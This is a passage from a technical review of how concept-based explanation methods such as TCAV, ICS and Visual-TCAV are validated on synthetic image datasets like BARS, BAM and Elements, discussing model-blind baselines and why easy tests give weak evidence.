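Here $f(I)$ is the network's output for image $I$, $E$ is an average over images, and $do(C = 1)$ means that the researcher sets the concept to "present" rather than selecting images that already show it. The distinction matters when concept and class are correlated. Suppose 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars are red, the rest are green, and a perfect network uses only orientation. Its average output for "horizontal" is 0.6 among red bars and 0.4 among green bars. The difference is 0.2, but recolouring a bar doesn't change the output, so the causal effect of colour is zero.

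Goyal and colleagues trained networks on several such mixtures. The table gives the effect of recolouring, an estimate of that effect from a generative model, and the TCAV score for colour.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Effect of recolouring | Estimate from generated images | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
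| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The estimate is for cases where the image can't be edited directly. The researchers trained a generator on images labelled with class and concept, used it to produce pairs that should differ only in the concept, and averaged the difference in the classifier's output. On BARS, the estimate was within 0.05 of the true effect every time. A variant that starts from a real image and generates only its counterpart did worse, estimating 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58.

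Goyal and colleagues conclude from such numbers that TCAV overestimates the importance of concepts. The comparison is partly unfair, because CaCE measures the size of a change in output, which a TCAV score ignores. If redness raises the output by 0.47 in every image, a TCAV score near 1 is correct.

The score of 0.76 in the top row is harder to justify, because recolouring has no measurable effect there and the score should therefore be near 0.5. In a more lopsided dataset, where 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, the network still learned to ignore colour, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0.

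They found a milder version of the problem in pictures built like those in BAM. They pasted one kind of object, always at the same size and in the same place, into bathrooms and showers. They chose these two scenes because networks confuse them. When the scenes were easy to tell apart, the network ignored the object. When the object appeared in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, instead of 60% and 40%, its true effect was more than five times as large (0.694 instead of 0.13), but its TCAV score rose only from 0.723 to 1.000.

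Their explanation is that TCAV picks up the correlation between concept and class in the data. They support this by reporting that TCAV gave colour an importance of zero when both colours were equally common in both classes. That figure is hard to interpret because a concept with no effect scores 0.5 on the usual scale. Later work also found misleading scores when concept and class were uncorrelated.

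### Encoded but not used

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a small three-layer network to name the orientation of the bars in images where colour was independent of orientation. The network classified every test image correctly, with practically no reliance on colour. When they recoloured the bars, the largest absolute change in predicted probability for each image averaged 0.0011 over the test set. Using absolute changes kept positive and negative effects from cancelling out.

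TCAV nevertheless gave colour a significant score in two of the three layers. The influence of colour was positive in the first two layers but negative in the last.

The linear classifiers behind the CAVs separated red bars from green ones perfectly in all three layers. Colour can therefore be read from the network's activations, even though the network doesn't use it for its decision. Colour is plainly visible in the pixels, and there is no particular reason for training to remove harmless information. Networks don't always keep such information, though. In a second network, which Schrouff and colleagues trained to name the colour, a linear classifier could hardly detect orientation. It scored 59, 54 and 51 in the three layers, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

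A perfect CAV therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the concept. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but the TCAV score doesn't reflect that difference because it depends only on their signs.

A toy network with two activations shows how much damage this can do. Let the first activation carry orientation and the second carry colour, and let the gradient of the score for "vertical" be $(3, 0.001)$ for every vertical bar. Orientation matters 3,000 times as much as colour. If the CAV for "green" is exactly $(0, 1)$, the sensitivity is 0.001 for every image. That is positive, so the TCAV score is 1. Now suppose we fit the CAV again on slightly different example images and get $(-0.01, 1)$, which is almost the same direction. The sensitivity becomes

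$$3 \times (-0.01) + 0.001 \times 1 = -0.029$$

for every image, and the TCAV score is 0. A tilt of about half a degree has turned "always raises the class score" into "always lowers it", and neither describes a network that ignores colour. Schrouff and colleagues observed the same pattern in real networks, where the scores of irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1 as they refitted the CAV on resampled images.

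The significance test removes only some of these cases. If the tilt is random, the scores average about 0.5 over many runs, and the test rejects the concept. If the same tilt recurs because the example images or the network's geometry favour one side, the scores are consistently 0 or consistently 1, and the concept passes. Correlated data can produce a recurring tilt, which would explain Goyal and colleagues' results, but the balanced bars show that the tilt can also recur when concept and class are uncorrelated.

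### Adding size back

Schrouff and colleagues propose Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), which keeps the size of the effect. Like integrated gradients, it compares an input with a reference. Let $a$ be the activations of the image, $a'$ those of the reference, $v$ the CAV, and $h_k$ the part of the network that turns activations into the probability of class $k$. Then

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; d\alpha$$

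The first factor is the distance between the image and the reference along the concept direction. The integral is the average slope of the class probability in that direction along the path between them. A concept gets a large score only if the image differs from the reference in that concept and the class probability changes with it. The researchers score a whole class by averaging the scores of its images.

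In the last layer of a two-class network the integral has a simple solution. Let $w$ be the weights of that layer, $p$ the predicted probability, and the reference a point where the network is undecided. Then

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \left(\frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)^2 (p - 0.5)$$

The term in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the weights. In the toy network, the cosine is almost exactly 1 for orientation, so a confidently classified vertical bar gets a score near 0.5. For the tilted colour CAV, the cosine is about −0.01 and the score is about 0.00005. The small tilt that flipped the TCAV score from 1 to 0 therefore has almost no effect on this score. The real network behaved similarly. Its ICS was close to 50% for the orientation of vertical bars, close to −50% for horizontal bars, and close to zero for colour.

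The square has two drawbacks. First, a mediocre CAV lowers the score sharply. A CAV that is 60 degrees off has a cosine of 0.5, so even a decisive concept gets only a quarter of its proper score. Second, replacing $v$ with $-v$ doesn't change ICS, because both factors in the general formula change sign. With a fixed reference such as a black image, "red" and its opposite "green" get the same score, so ICS can't show which of them favours the class, whereas TCAV is designed to.

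Schrouff and colleagues compared TCAV and ICS with a model contrast score, which contrasts the orientation network with the colour network. They take 0.5 as the ideal contrast for TCAV, because it should score 1 in the network that uses the concept and 0.5 in the network that doesn't. TCAV's median contrast was 0.00, 0.93 or 1.00, depending on the layer and concept, and in five of six cases its 95% interval ran from 0 to 1. With a black reference image, ICS had medians between 0.33 and 0.56 and much narrower intervals.

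Two different faults contribute to the TCAV figures. The colour network barely encodes orientation, so its CAV for orientation is close to a random direction, and a user who checked the CAV's accuracy would discard it. The orientation network's CAV for colour has perfect accuracy, so this check would not catch it.

Schrouff and colleagues tested three objects and three scenes from BAM, using large networks already trained on ordinary photographs. The table gives median contrasts in the last layer of one architecture, ResNet50, with the 95% interval for TCAV in brackets.

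| Concept | TCAV | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 |
| Bird | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.73 |
| Dog | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.89) | 0.92 |
| Bedroom | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 |
| Bowling alley | 0.06 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.83 |

ICS looks far better here, but its scores depend on a favourable choice of reference. The researchers made the reference by moving the image's own activations a distance of $\lambda = 100$ against the concept direction. With this reference, ICS is the drop in class probability that the move causes, and its sign does depend on the direction of the concept. They acknowledge that a small $\lambda$ makes every concept look unimportant and a large one can make every direction look relevant. They left the choice of $\lambda$ to future work.

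The same six contrasts fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 with a black image as the reference, and to between 0.03 and 0.06 with a reference where the network was undecided. Results were also weak in earlier layers. Even with the favourable reference, the contrast for "dog" was zero in the earliest layer reported. The researchers suspect that early layers have too many activations for the number of example images, so many directions separate the examples equally well and a fitted CAV is rarely the one the network uses. When they cut the number of examples per activation on BARS from 30 to 0.1, the contrast fell from 45% to 15%.

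Their paper also contains the closest substitute for the human test missing from the caption study. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures as a zebra. People were right 69% of the time with no explanation, 65% when they saw concept scores for the class as a whole, and 82% when they also saw the ICS scores for each picture. This task differs from picking the more important of two cues, because class-wide scores can't help much with odd individual pictures. The result still shows that people may gain little from a class-wide concept score, even when it is easy to read.

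### How BAM gave two opposite verdicts

TCAV ranked first on BAM in 2019 but failed on the same kind of data in 2021, mainly because the two teams scored it differently. The method hadn't changed, and part of the later study used the same network architecture.

Yang and Kim treat a higher contrast as always better. The highest possible contrast for TCAV is 1, which requires a score of 1 for "dog" in the object network and 0 in the scene network. But a TCAV score of 0 means that the dog lowers the scene score in every image. If dogs have no effect on the scene network's output, a contrast of 1 contains an error, which Yang and Kim count in TCAV's favour in their ranking. Schrouff and colleagues compare the contrast with 0.5, so they count the error against TCAV. Their median for "dog" in the last layer is 1.00, which would be a perfect result by Yang and Kim's standard.

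The right target for BAM may not be 0.5, though. When Yang and Kim removed the pasted object, the scene network became more confident on 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly, probably because the object had been hiding part of the scene. If adding an object lowers the scene score in most images, an accurate TCAV score would be well below 0.5 and the ideal contrast well above 0.5. The target of 0.5 is safer for BARS, because recolouring a bar hides nothing.

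The teams also summarised their results differently. Yang and Kim averaged the TCAV score over the layers that passed the significance test. Schrouff and colleagues report each layer separately, along with the spread over refitted CAVs. Their medians for "dog", from the earliest layer to the last, are 0.04, 0.37, 1.00 and 1.00. These average 0.60, which is a respectable contrast by either standard, but the average doesn't show that the value in the last two layers could be anything from 0 to 1. Schrouff and colleagues also use the highest TCAV score for any class in the network that should ignore the concept, so a spurious high score for one scene is enough to lower the contrast.

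Schrouff and colleagues found the most consistent failures on scenes. Yang and Kim computed TCAV scores only for the concept "dog", a test that would have missed most of these failures. In the deep layers, a linear classifier could recognise scenes well in both networks, but it could recognise objects well only in the object network. The object network thus encodes the scene, such as the bedroom around a backpack, even though its task doesn't require it, just as the orientation network encodes colour.

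Yang and Kim describe BAM as an easy test and say that methods that fail it should also fail harder ones. By that argument, the later result is more informative, because it shows a failure where the earlier study recorded a success.

### Elements

Nobody can list everything in a BAM photograph of a bedroom that a network might use, or say how similar two such concepts ought to be. To avoid this problem, *Explaining Explainability* introduced a fully artificial dataset called Elements in 2024. Each image contains several small shapes on a plain canvas. The researcher controls each shape's colour, brightness, size, form, texture, texture offset and position, and decides which combinations may occur and which define a class. Generating an image takes 0.004 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older dataset of rendered 3D objects, so it is practical to make many versions of Elements.

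A typical class is "contains a striped triangle". Because an image has several shapes, a network has to detect that the same shape is both striped and a triangle, not just that stripes and a triangle appear somewhere in the image. According to the paper, an accurate network must therefore be using the concepts as intended. This argument is stronger here than it would be for most datasets, but accuracy still doesn't measure how much the network relies on the concepts.

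#### Scores that change between layers

One experiment tested whether a concept gets the same TCAV score in every layer of a network. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The linear classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so inaccurate CAVs don't obviously explain the change.

To see how common this is, the paper compares the concept's TCAV score in each layer with the average score of random CAVs. If $q$ is the share of layers in which the concept's score is higher, the consistency is

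$$|2(q - 0.5)|$$

The agreement measure equals 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they split evenly. With four layers split three to one, it is 0.5. On Elements, the average was 0.84, with an even split in 5.5% of cases and a value of 0.5 or less in 23%. On a standard network trained on photographs, the average was 0.87, with a value of 0.5 or less in 14% of cases. Most scores therefore agree across layers, but testing a single layer carries a fair chance of reaching a conclusion that does not hold at other layers.

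The paper also gives a mathematical reason not to expect perfect agreement. It proves that adding a CAV to the activations in one layer can have the same effect, for every image, as adding another CAV in a later layer only if the part of the network between the two layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats with the first CAV as its period. Trained networks are very unlikely to have that form. CAVs with the same name in different layers are therefore better understood as representing related but different concepts, which also makes an average over layers, such as Yang and Kim's, hard to interpret.

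#### Concepts that share a direction

In Elements, a researcher can also vary how strongly two concepts are associated. The paper compares three versions of the dataset. When colours and shapes combined freely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, they showed a small positive similarity. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were nearly as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for colours that exclude each other pointed partly in opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green".

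This affected the TCAV scores for "striped triangles". In the free version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also had high scores, although the similarity between the CAVs was small. A small overlap is enough because TCAV counts the images with positive sensitivity, however small the sensitivity is. Suppose the gradient is $(3, 0)$ in every image, where the first activation is for "triangle" and the second for "red", and the CAV for "red" is $(0.2, 0.98)$. The sensitivity is then $0.6$ in every image, so "red" gets a score of 1 even though the network doesn't use it.

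The paper treats the score for "red" as a false positive because the network found all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. Since these included triangles of other colours, the network can recognise striped triangles without red, but red could still influence it. Only triangles can be red, so every red striped shape is a striped triangle, and a network could count redness as extra evidence without making a mistake. This could be tested directly by showing the network a red striped square, or by recolouring a striped triangle and recording the change in its score, as Goyal and colleagues did with bars. Overlapping CAVs probably account for much of the high score, but the network may also use red.

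#### Concepts tied to a place

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so the activations in many of its layers form a grid that roughly matches the picture. A CAV in such a layer contains a smaller vector for each position in the grid. The paper calculates the length of each of these vectors, which shows which parts of the picture contribute to the TCAV score.

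The lengths were about equal everywhere when the example images had stripes in random places, but close to zero on the right when the stripes were always on the left. The CAV from the second set of images means "stripes on the left", even if the user labelled it "stripes".

The researchers then trained a network on the class "striped triangles on the left". The general CAVs for stripes and triangles scored high, as did the CAVs built from examples on the left. The CAVs built from examples on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. These scores were correct, because position was part of the class definition. But a user who happened to collect striped examples on the right would get a low score for a CAV called "stripes" and could easily conclude that the network doesn't use stripes.

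## When is a dataset too easy to test an explanation method?

A test is too easy if explanation methods that ignore the classifier pass almost as often as methods that track what the classifier does. This has little to do with how hard the images are to classify. Researchers can build a demanding test from handwritten digits and a very easy one from detailed photographs.

Suppose every picture of class A has a red frame, every picture of class B has a blue one, and the classes don't differ in any other way. A researcher trains a network on these pictures and uses a concept method to score "red frame" and "striped" for class A. "Red frame" gets the higher score, which is correct, but a poor method could easily have produced the same result.

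One reason is that only the frame predicts the label. An accurate network therefore has to use the frame, and anyone who looks at the pictures can tell which feature it uses without examining the network. The dataset of geometric shapes in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* is of this kind, so its known answers are fairly reliable. But what Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call the ground truth of the data then coincides with the ground truth of the model, so a method can score well just by describing the data.

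The frame may also be so prominent in the activations that almost any concept vector detects it. Let the first of two activations carry the frame's colour, and let the gradient of the score for class A be $(3, 0)$ in every image. The correct CAV for "red frame" is $(1, 0)$. A badly fitted CAV that is 80 degrees off is about $(0.17, 0.98)$, which gives a sensitivity of $3 \times 0.17 = 0.51$. This is positive in every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the same as for the correct CAV. Half of all directions would score 1, so the test can't distinguish a good CAV from a nearly useless one.

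Colour is often easy to find. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes networks trained on images where two features, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly. Colour was the easiest feature to read from the trained networks, followed by shape and then texture. The order was the same in untrained networks, so colour's advantage doesn't depend on training.

A short list of candidate concepts also helps poor methods. With two concepts, a method that guesses at random is right half the time. Repeating the test on ten networks lowers the chance of guessing right every time to about 0.1%. But a method that always names colour will still pass all ten tests if colour is always the answer, so the researcher has to vary the correct answer across the networks.

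If the researcher checks only the top-scoring concept, false positives go unnoticed. A method that gives "red frame" a score of 0.95 and "striped" a score of 0.94 passes, although its user would conclude that the network relies on stripes almost as much as on the frame.

### Explanations that ignore the classifier

A baseline that doesn't use the trained classifier can reveal most of these problems. If it passes the test, passing doesn't require information about the classifier.

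Edge detectors are the best-known example. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which depends only on the picture. For concepts, an equally simple baseline is to measure how well each concept predicts the label:

$$B(c) = P(\text{class A} \mid c \text{ present}) - P(\text{class A} \mid c \text{ absent})$$

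In the frame dataset, "red frame" scores $1 - 0 = 1$. If half the pictures in each class have stripes, "striped" scores $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. A perfect explanation would rank the two concepts in the same order, but this rule uses only the labels and a list of which pictures show which concept, so it would give the same scores for a network with random weights.

The rule fails when a network ignores a feature that predicts the label. This happened with Goyal and colleagues' images of bars when 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. In that case, the baseline gives "red" a value of 0.8, which is wrong in the same direction as TCAV's result.

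### Why swapping the labels isn't enough

A common remedy is to train two networks on the same images with different labels, as Yang and Kim did in BAM. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld used a small version of this design. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits, then trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In the paper's examples, the saliency maps highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

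This design exposes an edge detector, which produces the same map for both networks, but not a baseline that uses the networks' labels and not the networks themselves. In BAM, every object appears equally often in every scene. For the object network, "dog" predicts the label "dog" perfectly, so $B = 1$. For the scene network, a tenth of the pictures are bedrooms whether or not they contain a dog, so $B = 0.1 - 0.1 = 0$. The contrast between the networks is 1, the highest possible score by Yang and Kim's standard. On TCAV's scale, where 0.5 means no effect, the baseline becomes $(1 + B)/2$. Its values are then 1 and 0.5, and the contrast is 0.5, which Schrouff and colleagues treat as ideal.

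Yang and Kim's ten extra scene networks, trained with dogs in one to ten of the scene classes, don't fully solve the problem either. If dogs appear only in bamboo forests, the presence of a dog raises the probability of "bamboo forest" from 10% to 100%, an increase of 0.9. The increase falls to 0.4 if dogs appear in two classes, 0.23 if they appear in three, and 0 if they appear in all ten. A baseline that reports this increase would therefore follow the general decline in the dog's importance, though perhaps not as closely as TCAV did.

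To expose a label-based baseline, which uses only the images and labels, a researcher needs two networks that are trained on the same images and labels but rely on different features. Suppose every 5 in a dataset is red and every 8 is green, so colour and shape both predict the label perfectly. The first network is an ordinary one, and the researcher recolours the digits to confirm that it uses colour. The second begins with a fixed step that averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel. If the red and green are equally strong, both become the same grey, so this network has to use shape. The baseline will give the same explanation for both networks. Since the correct explanations differ, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

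The averaging has to weight the colours equally. Ordinary greyscale conversion gives green about twice the weight of red, so the 8s would come out lighter than the 5s, and the network could use brightness instead of shape.

### Edge detectors against attribution methods

*XAI-TRIS* compares sixteen attribution methods with four baselines that ignore the model: two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), random numbers, and the image itself used as its own importance map. The study covers saliency maps and similar methods, not concept methods, but the same comparison would work for concepts.

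Each dataset contains 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The images show shapes made of four blocks, as in the game Tetris, on one of three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. There are four tasks.

| Task | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| LIN | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| MULT | The same shapes and places, but the shape multiplies the background values |
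| RIGID | A T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other |

One of the scores is the share of total importance that falls on the pixels of the answer key. If $F$ is the set of those pixels and $s_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$,

$$\mathrm{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

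In XOR, the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, or slightly more because their edges are blurred. A random map therefore scores about one eighth, so scores near that are no better than chance.

On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of the attribution methods in RIGID and XOR, probably because smoothing removes sharp edges from the background and leaves only the shape for an edge detector to find. The filter did well even though it mostly marks outlines. In a separate comparison of ways to highlight a shape, the outline did worst on the study's other main score, which measures how far the importance would have to move to match the answer key.

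The researchers set the contrast by making the shapes stronger until the networks reached at least 80% accuracy on average. This also made the task easier for the filter, which learns nothing. Reaching that accuracy with smoothed backgrounds took a signal weight of 0.02 in LIN but 0.375 in RIGID, where the shapes became very conspicuous. The paper therefore advises caution about the RIGID results.

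The comparison shows that a high score in these settings isn't evidence that a method has revealed anything about the network. It doesn't prove that the attribution methods were unfaithful, because smoothing creates suppressor variables in the background. A faithful method would lose points for marking these variables, while an edge detector hardly responds to them.

Stronger baselines are possible. In XOR, both shapes are always in the same place, so the answer key is the same for every image. A fixed map of those pixels would get a perfect score without using the network or even the image. The label-based rule $B$, however, fails in XOR. A light T and a light L are each equally common in both classes, so $B$ gives each a value of zero, although together they determine the class. A test on which one baseline fails can still be too easy for another, so researchers should try several.

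A baseline can also be partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested such baselines for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations of a language model's layer as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts restricted to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, on automated ratings of interpretability. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on how well single directions match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted changes to the model's output.

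These baselines aren't fully random, because the rest of the autoencoder still learns from the model's activations. One version also lets each direction move away from its random starting point until the cosine between the two falls to 0.8. A direction could then reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its starting point, so some directions may have become meaningful. Even so, scores this close suggest that a method can do well on the usual metrics without finding the model's real features.

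### What a pass is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the value of a pass if we know how often faithful and unfaithful methods pass. Suppose that half of all methods are faithful. On an easy test, 98% of faithful methods and 90% of unfaithful ones pass. On a harder test, 80% of faithful methods and 20% of unfaithful ones pass. (These numbers are invented.) After a pass on the easy test, the probability that the method is faithful is

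$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.52$$

The table gives the results for both tests.

| | Easy test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful methods that pass | 98% | 80% |
| Unfaithful methods that pass | 90% | 20% |
| Probability of faithfulness after a pass | 52% | 80% |
| Probability of faithfulness after a failure | 17% | 20% |

Passing the easy test barely changes the initial 50% probability that a method is faithful, because nine out of ten unfaithful methods also pass. Failing it is slightly stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than failing the harder test, but the easy test rejects only 6% of all methods.

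Each easy pass multiplies the odds that a method is faithful by $0.98/0.90 \approx 1.09$, while a pass on the harder test multiplies them by 4. If the tests were independent, it would take 17 easy passes to match one hard pass. They usually aren't independent, because a method that follows the correlation between concept and label will pass every single-cue dataset. After the first few easy passes, more of them add almost no evidence.

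Nobody knows the real pass rates, but researchers can estimate them roughly by running the test on explanations whose quality they know. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this for the metrics used to compare sparse autoencoders. He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and added a perfect one made from the true features and three that he had deliberately damaged. A useful metric should rise with the known quality. One metric, which measures how well an autoencoder can remove an unwanted cue from a biased classifier, fell as quality rose at some settings, so a good score at those settings would be evidence against an autoencoder.

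Tests with planted features could easily include the same controls. An explanation copied from the answer key should pass, and the label-based rule should fail. If both pass, the test can't distinguish a faithful explanation of the network from a description of the data.

### The defence of easy tests

Yang and Kim defend BAM by arguing that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too, but they concede that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct explanations of real images. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) make the same argument in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, which studies whether saliency maps help people choose between two models. They picked a simple task because a map that provides no useful information there is unlikely to help with a complex one.

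The argument is a reasonable one for rejecting methods that fail. In the invented example, failing the easy test lowers the probability that a method is faithful from 50% to 17%. But the argument doesn't justify endorsing methods that pass, and ranking first on BAM isn't much of a recommendation. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019) offers tests in which the researchers can guarantee certain facts about the model's behaviour, but warns that these are not enough to judge explainers in general, because the rest of the model's behaviour remains unknown.

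Korznikov and colleagues found a real example of the difference in experiments on artificial data. They generated activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many four types of sparse autoencoder recovered. In the simpler version, where every feature was equally common, a type called TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and the other three recovered almost none. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. The types that failed the simple test also did badly on the realistic one, which fits the defence. But TopK did much worse on the realistic test than its near-perfect result on the simple one suggested.

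Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call commonly used synthetic experiments too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. That seems too harsh if it includes results where a method fails, since the simple version of these experiments did reveal a serious problem in three types of autoencoder.

The defence also assumes that a failure is the method's fault, which isn't always true. Im and colleagues included an artificial "oracle" explanation designed to reveal the correct answer. People chose the better model 67.8% of the time without an explanation and 75.6% of the time with the oracle, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.25$). The study was small, and participants interpreted the oracle's simple patterns in very different ways. If people can't clearly benefit from an explanation that reveals the answer, the failure of an ordinary saliency map is little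 evidence about the map's quality.

An easy dataset can make an acceptable method fail. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for a trained network with maps for an untrained one, and rejected methods whose maps hardly changed. Yona and Greenfeld object that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a map for the untrained network may highlight the digit, as the correct map for the trained network does. The maps would then be similar even if the method depended on the network.

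They propose that researchers compare the maps over all the tasks to which an image could belong. If $S(x; M)$ is the map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is an untrained one, the effect of training is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big) \, P(t \mid x)$$

They used the ordinary task of naming the digit and a second task of deciding whether the bottom half of the picture is missing. Guided backpropagation had failed Adebayo and colleagues' check. Its map for an intact digit barely changes when the network learns to name digits, but it changes clearly when the network learns the second task.

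This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the network, but not that the method is good. In BAM, its maps hardly changed when the dog's importance changed a lot. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that such checks may be too weak to separate existing methods, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass their version.

### Coloured digits

In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tested a concept method on handwritten 5s and 8s. They coloured all the 5s red and all the 8s green, and trained a network to tell the digits apart. Their method uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. It finds activation maps in the network under test that resemble maps in CLIP, and replaces the CLIP maps with them. The researchers then check whether the replacement moves CLIP towards captions about colour or about shape.

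The method identified colour as the dominant concept. When the researchers converted the images to greyscale and trained a new network, the method identified shape. Both answers are plausible, and the dataset does include a competing feature, since shape predicts the label as well as colour does. Colour and shape also occupy the same pixels, which makes it hard to separate them with a saliency map.

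But the only candidates are colour and shape, and the researchers check only which of the two scores higher. They say that a perfect transplant should give 100% for colour and 0% for shape, but that their scores can't be read this way because the transplant carries over only 16.9% of the network's activation maps. A false positive for the weaker concept would therefore go unnoticed. The correct answer for the first network was also predictable, because networks tend to prefer colour when colour and shape are equally informative.

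Koller and colleagues report no model-blind baseline. A very simple one that answers "colour" if the images are coloured and "shape" if they are grey would have passed. The greyscale network would be a much better control if the conversion to grey were a fixed first step inside the network. The researchers could then show the same coloured images to both networks and to CLIP, and this baseline would be wrong about one of the networks.

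The transplant needs its own control. The researchers measure only the change in CLIP's responses, to exclude any preference CLIP already had. But replacing thousands of activation maps may damage CLIP's recognition of shapes more than its recognition of colours, whichever network the new maps come from. The greyscale result doesn't rule this out, because the colour captions have little to match in grey pictures. Transplanting maps from an untrained network would show how much of the shift comes from the damage.

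The validation shows that the method can produce the expected answer in two cases, but it is weak evidence that the answer comes from the network rather than from the pictures.

### Tags on photographs

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that estimates how much a concept contributes to a class score and where in the image the network recognises it. The method multiplies a map of where the concept's vector matches the activations by the contribution of those activations to the class score, as estimated by integrated gradients. Unlike a TCAV score, the result reflects the size of the effect.

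For validation, they used the zebras, taxis and cucumbers of Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, but replaced the captions with tags. A tag is a letter in a coloured square of random size at a random position. Zebras had a purple Z, taxis a magenta T and cucumbers a cyan C. They trained five networks on datasets where 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images had a tag. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on images with the wrong tags, so that taxis had a Z, cucumbers a T and zebras a C.

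As tags became more common in training, accuracy on the wrongly tagged images fell. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks classified as taxis because of the T. The networks made little use of the Z. The network trained with tags on every image classified anything without a T or a C as a zebra, whether or not a Z was present. This also explains its accuracy of 36.2% on images without tags, which is close to the one third it would get by classifying every image as a zebra.

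The label-based baseline would have failed this test. If the three classes are equally large, $B$ is the same for all three tags.

| Images with tags | $B$ for each tag | $B$ for each object |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The baseline treats the Z as equal to the T and the C, although the networks largely ignored the Z. It never ranks a tag above an object, although the T overrode the cucumber in many images. Visual-TCAV gave the Z an importance of nearly zero in the network trained with tags on every image, where the Z predicted the label perfectly. This is good evidence that its scores reflect the network and not just the data. De Santis and colleagues don't report a model-blind baseline, and the informative case of the Z arose because the networks happened to ignore a tag that was meant to affect their predictions.

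TCAV's result for the Z was also correct. Its scores for the objects were very similar in the first four networks. De Santis and colleagues count this against TCAV because the objects mattered less as tags became more common. But all four networks classified at least 95% of untagged images correctly, so they could all recognise the objects, and a method that measures only the direction of an effect should give them similar scores.

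The result for the Z doesn't show whether the network encoded the Z at all. Visual-TCAV uses its map of where the network recognises a concept as a mask, so a concept that the network doesn't encode gets a score near zero whatever the gradients are. If the network discarded the Z, the test didn't cover the case in which TCAV failed on the coloured bars, where the network encoded a concept perfectly but didn't use it. Training a linear classifier to detect the Z in the activations would show whether the network encoded it.

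The answer key for taxis is also weaker than it looks. Taxis with the wrong tag always had a Z, which the networks ignored. High accuracy on those pictures therefore shows that the networks could recognise a taxi without its T, but not that they would still recognise it next to a misleading tag that they used. The researchers could have tested that by putting a C on the taxis.

Each tag combines a letter, a colour and a square, and the researchers built the concept vectors from examples of whole tags. Visual-TCAV would therefore report "T tag" both for a network that reacted only to magenta and for one that recognised the letter T. The method also discards negative contributions for networks with more than two classes, so it couldn't show that the last network classified a picture as a zebra because the picture had neither a T nor a C.

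## Can the methods find a feature that nobody thought to name?

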